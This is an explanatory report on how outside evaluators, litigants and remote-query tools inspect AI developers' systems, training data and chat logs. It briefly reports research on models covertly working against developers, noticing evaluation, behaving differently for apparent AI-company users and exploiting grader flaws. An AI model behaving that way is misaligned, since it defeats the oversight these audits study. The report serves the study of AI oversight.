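| Anthropic | METR | Six people, ongoing | Risk levels, incidents and practices | No veto; narrowly defined redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Not stated | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports, with redactions |
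| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | METR | Not stated | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Not stated | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

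Altman's promise is harder to reconcile with these terms. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. Anthropic has come much closer to meeting its own commitment, though only with METR.

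### Why evaluators would work on site

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes the fullest case for the plan. Eight researchers, five of them at the research organisation GovAI, published it nine days after Amodei's essay. They argue that evaluators can safely see more inside a developer's offices than they could from outside.

Their argument starts with the risks that arise when a company uses its own models to write code, run experiments and train other models. To judge these risks, an evaluator has to see which permissions the AI agents have and whether anyone is monitoring them. A developer could open its live systems to a remote evaluator, but it would have to send access credentials over the internet. Stolen credentials are one of the most common ways into an organisation, and leaked keys can keep working for months. An attacker with an evaluator's access might steal weights, remove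 safety controls or insert a backdoor. When the evaluator works on site, the developer controls the room, the computer and the network, so it can open more of its systems at the same level of risk.

Evaluators working inside the company can compare what it tells them with what they see. The developer could instead build a copy of its systems for remote evaluators, but the real systems change constantly, and an outsider would find it hard to confirm that the copy still matched them.

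This argument rests on reasoning, since nobody has measured how often on-site and remote audits lead to leaks. Part of the security also comes from the managed computer, which an evaluator could use off-site. The researchers still prefer on-site work because they expect it to give evaluators more context and the developer more control.

They divide the design of an assessment into seven questions.

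| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
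| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | If not continuously, on a schedule and after serious events |
| On what terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
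| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; later also government, as a last resort |

The researchers want developers to grant any further request for access unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluator that reason. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is weaker because it leaves the decision to OpenAI. But Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

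Evaluators can check the three sources of information against one another. Documents show what a company thinks its safeguards do, tests on live systems show whether they work, and staff can describe practices that nobody has written down. To assess alignment, evaluators may also need white-box access to checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model whose rate of written remarks about being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. A model may also behave badly partway through training and later stop showing it, so an evaluator who sees only the finished version could miss the problem.

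Several evaluators have proposed how to use such access. The GovAI paper credits OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for studying data without taking it from its owner, and Transluce with identifying technical priorities and pilot methods. The tests for which it cites Transluce include checking whether training rewards models for exploiting flaws in the grading, and whether training makes their written reasoning a less reliable sign of harmful behaviour. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this design and covers four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. With a specific claim, both sides know which records matter, but an evaluator who checks only the developer's claims may miss a danger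 that the developer never considered.

### Safeguards from other industries

Developers worry about how much secret information evaluators could take with them. Other industries already let outsiders examine secrets on the owner's premises, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* draws on those industries for most of its safeguards.

Banks inspected by the European Central Bank have to give inspectors secured offices and individual workstations in a lockable room. A lock also keeps the host's staff away from the inspectors' notes if the inspectors hold the key.

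The same inspectors receive read-only accounts, so they can look at the bank's systems but not change them. Such accounts would suit an AI auditor who studies logs, documents or training data. Fine-tuning a model or attacking a monitor requires making changes, so an auditor would have to do either on an isolated copy.

The idea of using company-managed devices comes from US federal security standards, which limit how people can handle an organisation's information on equipment it does not own, including personal phones and laptops. If the developer issues the laptop, it can log the evaluator's activity, block copying and cut off access immediately. But it can also see the evaluator's unpublished tests, which auditors have reasons to protect.

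Escorts are routine in US rooms accredited for classified intelligence. Visitors hand over their electronic devices, and cleared staff always accompany anyone without a clearance. In international nuclear safeguards, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" within a facility, and the inspected state can send representatives with them. An escort can keep an evaluator away from unrelated projects, but it would be a bad idea to have one present when the evaluator interviews an employee who has a complaint about the company.

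Companies that plan to merge use clean rooms to compare sensitive information while they are still competitors. A clean room is an isolated room or computer system that logs every access, and nobody may remove material from it. AI developers have a similar worry about sharing sensitive information with an evaluator, who may later work with a rival.

The idea of screening comes from secure facilities where researchers analyse health records and official statistics, and staff check the results before anything leaves. An AI developer could similarly have lawyers review an evaluator's notes, or have a third party hold the notes in escrow. The GovAI researchers warn that too much control over notes would undermine the audit's independence, so it matters whose lawyers review them.

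Nobody can screen what an evaluator remembers, but cooling-off periods can restrict where evaluators work next. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from an institution they have supervised. That rule mainly discourages examiners from going easy on a future employer. To protect the developer's secrets, the researchers would also apply a cooling-off period to jobs with its competitors. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee who may be free to join a competitor. But the restrictions would also make it harder to recruit evaluators.

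### Reading rooms and locked-down laptops

In 2024, Volkov and colleagues proposed secure reading rooms, a stricter version of these physical controls. Besides keeping out phones and storage devices, the rooms are soundproof, block electromagnetic signals and have armed guards, and staff regularly search them for hidden devices.

The plan's milder alternative is a locked-down laptop. It has no USB port, printer connection or video output, and its operating system does little more than check the user's identity and connect to the company's research system. The weights stay on the company's machines, and the auditor receives only what appears on the screen and sends only what they type. Software could monitor for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely.

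Someone typing 40 words a minute enters about four characters a second. At one byte per character, copying the hypothetical one-terabyte model by hand would take about 7,900 years. A camera pointed at the screen could capture data much faster, so the laptop gives the most protection in a room where visitors have handed in their phones.

Volkov and colleagues think reading rooms could easily be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI companies, where several groups could share them. They did not calculate the cost. A shared room also needs either a connection to the developer's computers or a copy of the model, and providing a copy would mean moving the weights, which auditing in place is meant to avoid.

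### Objections and replies

Evaluators inside a company will learn things that the company didn't intend to show them. They may overhear a conversation, or an employee may tell them about a worry not yet raised with management. The developer may regard this as a leak, even if the evaluators consider it valuable evidence.

Anthropic deals with this risk mainly by withholding a few kinds of information. Clubic reports that the company withholds details of model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when they matter enough. METR's embedded team also cannot share its work with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

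OpenAI controls conversations more tightly. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. According to terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing a rumour or misunderstanding as fact, but it also discourages employees from raising concerns in confidence and lets OpenAI decline to confirm an embarrassing but true account. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

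Written findings also create legal risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that never invites evaluators has no such report to hand over, so a voluntary system may penalise the more open companies. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the developer of a legal demand and seek confidential treatment. The researchers accept that developers will still have to bear much of this risk, since an audit that could never find anything damaging would provide little assurance.

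Critics also doubt that evaluators can stay independent of the companies they evaluate. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he tells Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors with a desk and a badge will join the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

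The GovAI researchers suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. With rotation, the team loses knowledge of the company's systems, so outside review looks more practical while evaluators are scarce. Under either remedy, the company still picks its evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. Nuclear safeguards similarly require states to consent to individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. But unlike a state that rejects an inspector, an AI company can pick a friendlier organization to evaluate it.

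The shortage of evaluators may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that bank examiners have whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

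In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The money could pay to train many evaluators, but it also ties a large evaluator financially to the company it evaluates.

Each assessment also takes time from the host's engineers, security staff and lawyers. The GovAI researchers expect standard contracts and a dedicated liaison to reduce this burden, and note that much of the work resembles bringing in a new employee. They compare the burden with the cost of an incident that an audit might have prevented. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Without figures for the burden of an assessment or the cost of an incident, the comparison is only suggestive.

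Working inside a company can affect an evaluator's test results. In August 2026, Transluce found that frontier models adapt to who the user appears to be, Krywko reports. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. An evaluator on an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Evaluators could check for this using transcripts of ordinary use, although Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, warns that sampling transcripts does not reveal new problems before they happen.

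### The dispute over publication

Days before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to a Reuters follow-up that NDTV carried. Another said that the information a company most wants to protect can also be evidence of how dangerous its model is.

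A month earlier, on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had called on all frontier companies to host evaluators under five conditions. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
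2. Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction is time-limited and protects only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
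5. Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except where sensitive data belongs to customers or other outsiders.

Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they are asking for terms that their own organisations would use, though all signed in a personal capacity. The first condition raises a question about Accenture, which makes its money by helping businesses adopt AI. The dispute that Reuters described could still arise under the third condition, which allows redactions to protect "critical interests in intellectual property" but does not specify who decides which interests are critical.

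*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers have only narrow redaction rights and that evaluators state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. It also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings but not the fact that a review took place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the reports the public most needs. The paper's final recommendation is a guarantee that developers cannot block findings.

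OpenAI has asked for a delay as well as redactions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles the company published in September include time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but a company doesn't need time to fix an account of its past conduct.

The agreements signed in November limit publication in different ways. Apollo has the better terms on redaction, since OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to redact any non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and has agreed not to publish results about such models. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the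 OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can read about risks in those models that the public report must leave out.

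## Inspecting OpenAI's training data in the copyright lawsuits

OpenAI chose the evaluators it announced in November 2026, and it can refuse their requests. It had less choice in 2024, when authors and newspapers suing it for copyright infringement began to search its training data. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other in a stage called discovery, and a judge can enforce the demand.

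Authors including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman sued OpenAI in California. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York in December 2023, and the Daily News and other papers also sued there. All the plaintiffs wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained its models on their work. OpenAI argues that such training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. In each state, the parties negotiated a protocol for inspecting the training data, and a judge then made it a court order.

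### Rules from source-code review

Courts already had a procedure for evidence that a company does not want copied. In software disputes, the company commonly puts its source code on a secured computer in a locked room. The other side's experts read the code there, take notes and ask for printouts of short passages to use in court.

The protocols for training data adapt this procedure. The New York court's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024) refers to "Source Code Computers" in one clause. The same court allowed discovery into ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection, according to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). In a separate California case, Anthropic and three authors proposed a single procedure for inspecting training data and source code in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding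 Training Data and Source Code Inspection Protocol* (2025).

A frontier model's training data is too large for anyone to read, whereas an expert can read the important parts of a program. OpenAI told the New York court that the plaintiffs wanted access to several hundred terabytes of text. At six bytes a word, 100 terabytes would hold about 17 trillion words. The plaintiffs therefore had to search the data with their own programs, which required software, computing power and permission to leave searches running overnight.

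### Inside the inspection room

The California authors reached their agreement with OpenAI in September 2024. Futurism describes it as the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view its training data. The inspection had to take place in a secure room at the company's San Francisco offices, on a computer with no access to the internet or other networks. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that the authors were looking for details of how OpenAI had used their works.

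The New York order followed on 4 October. The table compares it with the protocol proposed in the Anthropic case.

| | OpenAI, New York | Anthropic, California (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Place | OpenAI's San Francisco offices or a secure site it chooses | Anthropic's San Francisco offices or a secure site it chooses |
| Hours | 8.30 to 5 on business days; automated searches can run day and night | 9 to 5 on business days |
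| Machine | A secured laptop connected to the computer that holds the data | A secured computer with no internet access |
| Tools | Tools for viewing and searching; others on seven days' notice, if OpenAI approves | Python and four named packages for analysing data and text; others on five days' notice |
| Visitors | Lawyers and experts who have signed a non-disclosure agreement, named five business days ahead | The same, named three days ahead |
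| Notes | No copied training data; statistics and file names allowed | No copied data; file names allowed |
| Excerpts | "Reasonable and limited portions", supplied or refused within seven business days | "Reasonable portions", supplied or refused within five business days |

Visitors to OpenAI's room had to show photo identification, sign a log and leave phones, cameras and storage devices outside. OpenAI could watch them from outside the room, but only to check that they did not copy or transmit the data. OpenAI also had to provide an unmonitored room nearby, with internet access, where visitors could talk freely.

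The plaintiffs could leave with measurements of the training data without taking the data itself. They could write notes on a separate computer and copy them onto a storage device at the end of the day, under supervision. The notes could include the number of matches a search had found, file sizes and scores for how closely two texts matched.

To take out an excerpt, the plaintiffs' inspectors saved it in a folder called "Print Request", with its file name and line numbers. OpenAI then had to supply an electronic copy or object that the request was excessive or unjustified. If the two sides could not agree, the plaintiffs could ask the judge to decide. The order set no page limit. Everything the inspectors took out was for "attorneys' eyes only", a level of confidentiality that generally keeps evidence from the opposing company's staff.

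The plaintiffs inspected OpenAI's commercial language models as well as its data, according to a letter to the court from the Daily News (2025). In the letter, the Daily News also asked for access to a Microsoft model called Deucalion.

Courts sometimes order companies to hand over training data instead of keeping it in place. In January 2025 the California court ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, English Colang. OpenAI had offered only documents of more than 20,000 words, and argued that producing everything would be burdensome and put the data on a less secure system. The authors replied that a subset would not reveal every infringement. Debevoise reports that the judge sided with them but required a new security protocol, which the parties filed under seal. In a similar case against Meta, the court ordered the company to disclose more about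 its datasets but thought handing over the raw data would be too burdensome because of its size.

### The cost of searching

The newspapers began their inspection in October 2024, and within three weeks they wanted OpenAI to do it instead. The New York Times and Daily News (2024) set out their complaints in a joint letter with OpenAI on 1 November. They had spent 27 person-days in what they called the "sandbox" and had found millions of their works, but did not know how many had yet to be found. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said OpenAI had refused or delayed some of their software and shut down searches in progress.

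OpenAI blamed most of the trouble on badly written searches that had overloaded the file system. It said the disruptions stopped once the plaintiffs managed the machine's resources properly, and that other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly. It also said it had built a powerful virtual machine, installed hundreds of tools and loaded tens of gigabytes of the newspapers' data. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs had also asked for audio and mapping tools, and for some software that did not exist.

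OpenAI provided and paid for the computing environment, and the newspapers paid for their lawyers, experts and any licensed software they brought. The newspapers asked the judge to make OpenAI identify which of their works it had used for each family of models from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that it could not easily identify particular content in the data and that the newspapers' formal requests would require almost 500 million separate answers.

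OpenAI offered to run some of the more clearly defined searches itself. That would have saved the newspapers money, but they would have had to trust the company they were suing to search thoroughly. A list of searches can also reveal a legal strategy, and American law usually lets lawyers keep their preparation for a case, known as work product, from the other side.

### The erased search results

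OpenAI had given the newspapers two virtual machines, and on 14 November 2024 its engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of them. The newspapers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data since the start of the month, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)* (2024).

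OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the original folder structure or all the file names. Without these, the newspapers could not use the results to show where in the training data their articles appeared. They had to repeat weeks of work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*. The training data was unaffected. In a letter quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the newspapers said they had "no reason to believe" that OpenAI had erased the results on purpose.

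OpenAI denies that it destroyed anything. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a drive meant only for temporary files. According to OpenAI, the Times was wrongly storing results on that drive, and no data was lost because the Times could run the searches again.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The newspapers could recreate the results, as OpenAI says, but they had to pay for the same work twice. Even if they asked for the change and chose the wrong drive, they depended on OpenAI's engineers to warn them what the change would do.

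An auditor working on its own computer would normally keep a backup elsewhere. The New York protocol made that difficult because only notes and approved excerpts could leave the room. The newspapers might have preserved part of their work by recording file names and match scores in their notes each day. A better protocol would require the host to back up the auditor's results and get the auditor's written agreement before changing the machine. The host could keep the backup encrypted on its own premises, so that neither side had to reveal its secrets.

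### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers also wanted to find out whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles for users. This required ChatGPT's logs, which contained the private conversations of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

OpenAI said it could not search its logs directly because it compressed old conversations before storing them. It would have to decompress billions of them to find every mention of The New York Times. The parties agreed to use a sample instead. The newspapers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later sought 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, dated from December 2022 to November 2024.

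OpenAI was meanwhile deleting other conversations, some at users' request. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where privacy law might require deletion. The New York court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty as of 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

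In October 2025 the newspapers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI proposed to search it for them and hand over only the relevant conversations. OpenAI (2025) describes the method in a court filing:

1. OpenAI would remove names, contact details and identifying numbers from all 20 million conversations.
2. It would search them for agreed terms and for *n*-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words that also appear in the newspapers' articles.
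3. It would give the newspapers the conversations that matched.
4. For the rest, it would supply only the output of classifiers, programs that sort conversations by subject or purpose.

The newspapers' expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations would be relevant to their works, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI argued that it should not have to expose all the others to find so few. Its process for removing identities did not remove medical details, trading strategies and other private facts, which can sometimes be used to identify people. In 2006 the internet company AOL published searches by 650,000 anonymised users, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

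OpenAI also complained of a double standard because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chatbot logs. OpenAI cited an earlier case in which an appeals court blocked the release of thousands of wiretapped conversations because the judge had not first limited disclosure to the relevant ones.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She reasoned that conversations containing the newspapers' text were relevant to their claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for unrelated purposes. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards she relied on: the logs were reduced from tens of billions to 20 million, identities were removed, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use the evidence.

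District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). But he was reviewing her rulings for clear error, and found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*), which is a weaker endorsement than finding that she had chosen the best method.

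OpenAI had the better argument on privacy, since its plan would have withheld nearly all the conversations from the newspapers. But the plan would have let OpenAI produce the evidence for its own defence. The newspapers could not have checked whether a classifier had labelled a conversation correctly, and a search for matching words would have missed articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The newspapers could have avoided both problems by running their own programs on the logs inside OpenAI, as they had with the training data.

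The eventual arrangement may have been close to that. OpenAI says it complied with the order by giving access to the conversations under tight controls, designed to stop the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant. If so, the newspapers could search all the records but could not freely take copies away.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. The logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

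### Whether OpenAI could have searched all along

On 9 July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden for two years that it could search both its training data and its logs for their content. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) reports that they based the motion on the second deposition (questioning under oath) of Vincent Monaco, who testified on OpenAI's behalf. The public version of the motion leaves out what Monaco admitted, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is.

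The newspapers also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable, according to CADE's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* (2026). OpenAI denies misrepresenting its abilities or breaking the preservation order. It opposed the motion for sanctions in August, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). One possible penalty would bar the company from relying on the 20 million conversations in its defence.

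If the allegation is true, the newspapers may have spent months on searches that OpenAI could have run for them. Any auditor working in place faces a similar risk, because the host knows its systems far better than the auditor does and can say that a request is technically impossible. Monaco gave that testimony only because Wang ordered a second deposition after finding him unprepared for the first. The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic can interview staff but cannot make them testify under oath.

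### How a lawsuit differs from a safety audit

A court's power also has limits that would frustrate a safety auditor. Only someone with a legal claim can use it, and only to get evidence relevant to that claim. The process can also be slow. The newspapers first asked about the training data in February 2024 and did not enter the room until October, though OpenAI says it had offered access in June on much the same terms. An auditor assessing a model before its release could not usually wait that long.

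The newspapers' question was unusually well defined because they knew the text of their own articles and could load it onto OpenAI's machine to look for matches. A safety auditor might use the same method to check whether a training set contained the questions from a published test. The method would be much less useful for finding text planted to poison the model, because the auditor would not know the wording in advance. Voluntary remote analysis of training data may offer more room to experiment with such open-ended searches.

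The newspapers suing OpenAI have a financial reason to find as many copied articles as possible, and OpenAI has a financial reason to concede as few as it can. Both sides therefore check each other's claims closely, but this conflict discourages the informal help that METR's researchers received from OpenAI's staff. When a search failed, the newspapers and OpenAI argued about it in letters to a judge.

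Lawyers look for evidence that will win their case, and they have no duty to tell the public about other problems they notice. Some findings eventually become public in court filings. One filing, unsealed in September 2026, alleges that OpenAI took more than 10 million articles, almost a third of them from the Times (Axadle, *NYT Says Microsoft and OpenAI Knew Content Use Constituted Theft*). By November the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). They have asked Stein to decide the case without a trial, but Axadle does not expect a ruling until 2027.

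## Querying a training dataset that stays with its owner

The newspapers' experts had to visit a secure room to search OpenAI's training data on a machine that OpenAI controlled. A remote query requires no visit. The auditor writes a program and sends it to the owner of the data, who reviews it, runs it on the private data and returns only the result. EleutherAI, a non-profit that researches language models, worked with OpenMined to demonstrate the method on a training dataset, using OpenMined's software. An earlier OpenMined project used remote queries to study how two online platforms recommend posts and videos.

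### Searching for three microbes

OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a data owner offer two versions of a dataset. Outsiders can see only the mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but contains no real private values. The demonstration had six steps:

1. EleutherAI, as the owner, made mock data available.
2. The evaluator studied it to learn how the documents were stored, and wrote a search program.
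3. The evaluator tested the program on the mock data and corrected any errors.
4. The evaluator submitted the code to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes.
5. The approved code ran on the real data, on EleutherAI's side.
6. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary.

The evaluator wanted to know whether the dataset contained text about three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). These fairly harmless agents stood in for the pathogens that would matter in a real audit. The dataset had just over 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web text, but it also included a non-public collection from the UK AI Safety Institute with a lot of material about the three agents.

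The program scored each document using a standard method called TF-IDF. In its basic form, the score is *f* × log(*N*/*n*), where *f* is how often the search term appears in the document, *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the term. A document scores highly if the search term appears in it often and in few other documents.

In the table, precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

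| Search term | Share of dataset returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

The search found relevant documents for all three agents, which was enough to answer the yes-or-no question. It was much less reliable for collecting those documents. About eight in nine of the documents it returned for RSV were irrelevant, and it missed 40 per cent of the relevant ones. EleutherAI thinks "subtilis" worked best because people write it in fewer ways, and suggests choosing terms more carefully or searching by meaning.

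EleutherAI could calculate recall only because it already knew which documents were relevant. An auditor of a real training set would have no such list, so if a search found nothing, the auditor could not tell whether the dataset was clean or the search had missed relevant documents. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure how well their method works before they send it.

### The work of reviewing

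The search flagged roughly 60 documents, and EleutherAI used its knowledge of the subject to inspect the results before releasing anything. It says the whole project lasted several months, but not how many hours the inspection or the code review took.

Sixty documents take little time to check, but a frontier developer would have far more. If a search flagged the same share of a hypothetical dataset of a billion documents, it would return 300,000. At a minute each, one person would need 5,000 hours to inspect them, or about two and a half years of full-time work. If the owner released only counts, it would have much less to read, but the auditor would learn less.

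Someone also needs to read the auditor's code carefully, because PySyft accepts almost any Python program. A dishonest auditor could write one that hides a private document inside an innocent-looking table of numbers.

The evaluator saw only the summary, not the documents, which protects the owner's data but makes mistakes hard to diagnose. Closer inspection showed that many of the documents the search had missed were about commercial products and laboratory reagents. An evaluator with only the summary could not have discovered this, so EleutherAI suggests that owners might release small samples.

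### The Christchurch Call audits

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. New Zealand and France then launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and online companies promised, among other things, to examine whether the companies' algorithms steer people towards violent extremist content. In 2023 a project under the Call gave four outside researchers remote access to records from LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion.

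Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenMined, explain in *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) that the two companies protected their data differently. LinkedIn added noise to its results through differential privacy and set a privacy budget. OpenDP, whose software added the noise, reports that each row of LinkedIn's data represented the top post in one user's feed during one session.

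| | LinkedIn | Dailymotion |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 70 million rows | 10 million video recommendations |
| Protection | Differential privacy, with a budget for each query | Staff approved each query by hand |
| Main questions | Which industries appear in feeds, and how algorithms distribute job adverts | Whether algorithms promote sexual or violent videos |
| Share of recommendations going to the top 10 per cent | 25 per cent with the AI ranker | 75 per cent with the main algorithm |

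*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Dailymotion gives each video a suggestiveness score based on signs of sex and violence. Its main algorithm, which handled 77 per cent of traffic, recommended videos at all levels of suggestiveness, while two others recommended only videos with scores in the lower half of the range.

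On LinkedIn, technology, finance and law were two to three times as prominent as their share of American jobs would predict. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias, but the difference may only reflect who posts on LinkedIn. The audits were more successful as a test of access, because outsiders answered questions about live commercial systems without seeing any user's record. Beers and Toner say Dailymotion and the researchers also avoided an extensive legal review.

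Wagh and colleagues say the LinkedIn study would have been impossible without mock data, but the mock data was smaller and tidier than the real data, which had many extreme values. Programs that worked on the mock data ran into unexpected problems on the real data, and the researchers had to send further requests to find out why. Under a privacy budget, such requests can use up part of the allowance before the auditors have answered their main question.

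Making the mock data more realistic would reduce this waste, but auditors still could not study it in place of the real data. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* reports that synthetic datasets tend to hide disparities between groups, even when designed to resemble real ones.

### How a privacy budget works

An exact count can reveal information about one person. Suppose a company reports that 412 users asked its chatbot about a certain illness, and then 411 after one user deletes their account. Anyone who knows who left can work out that this person asked about the illness. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to the counts to make the two answers hard to tell apart.

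Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let *M* be a calculation that includes random noise. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much any result can reveal about one record. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely, because e^0.1 ≈ 1.11.

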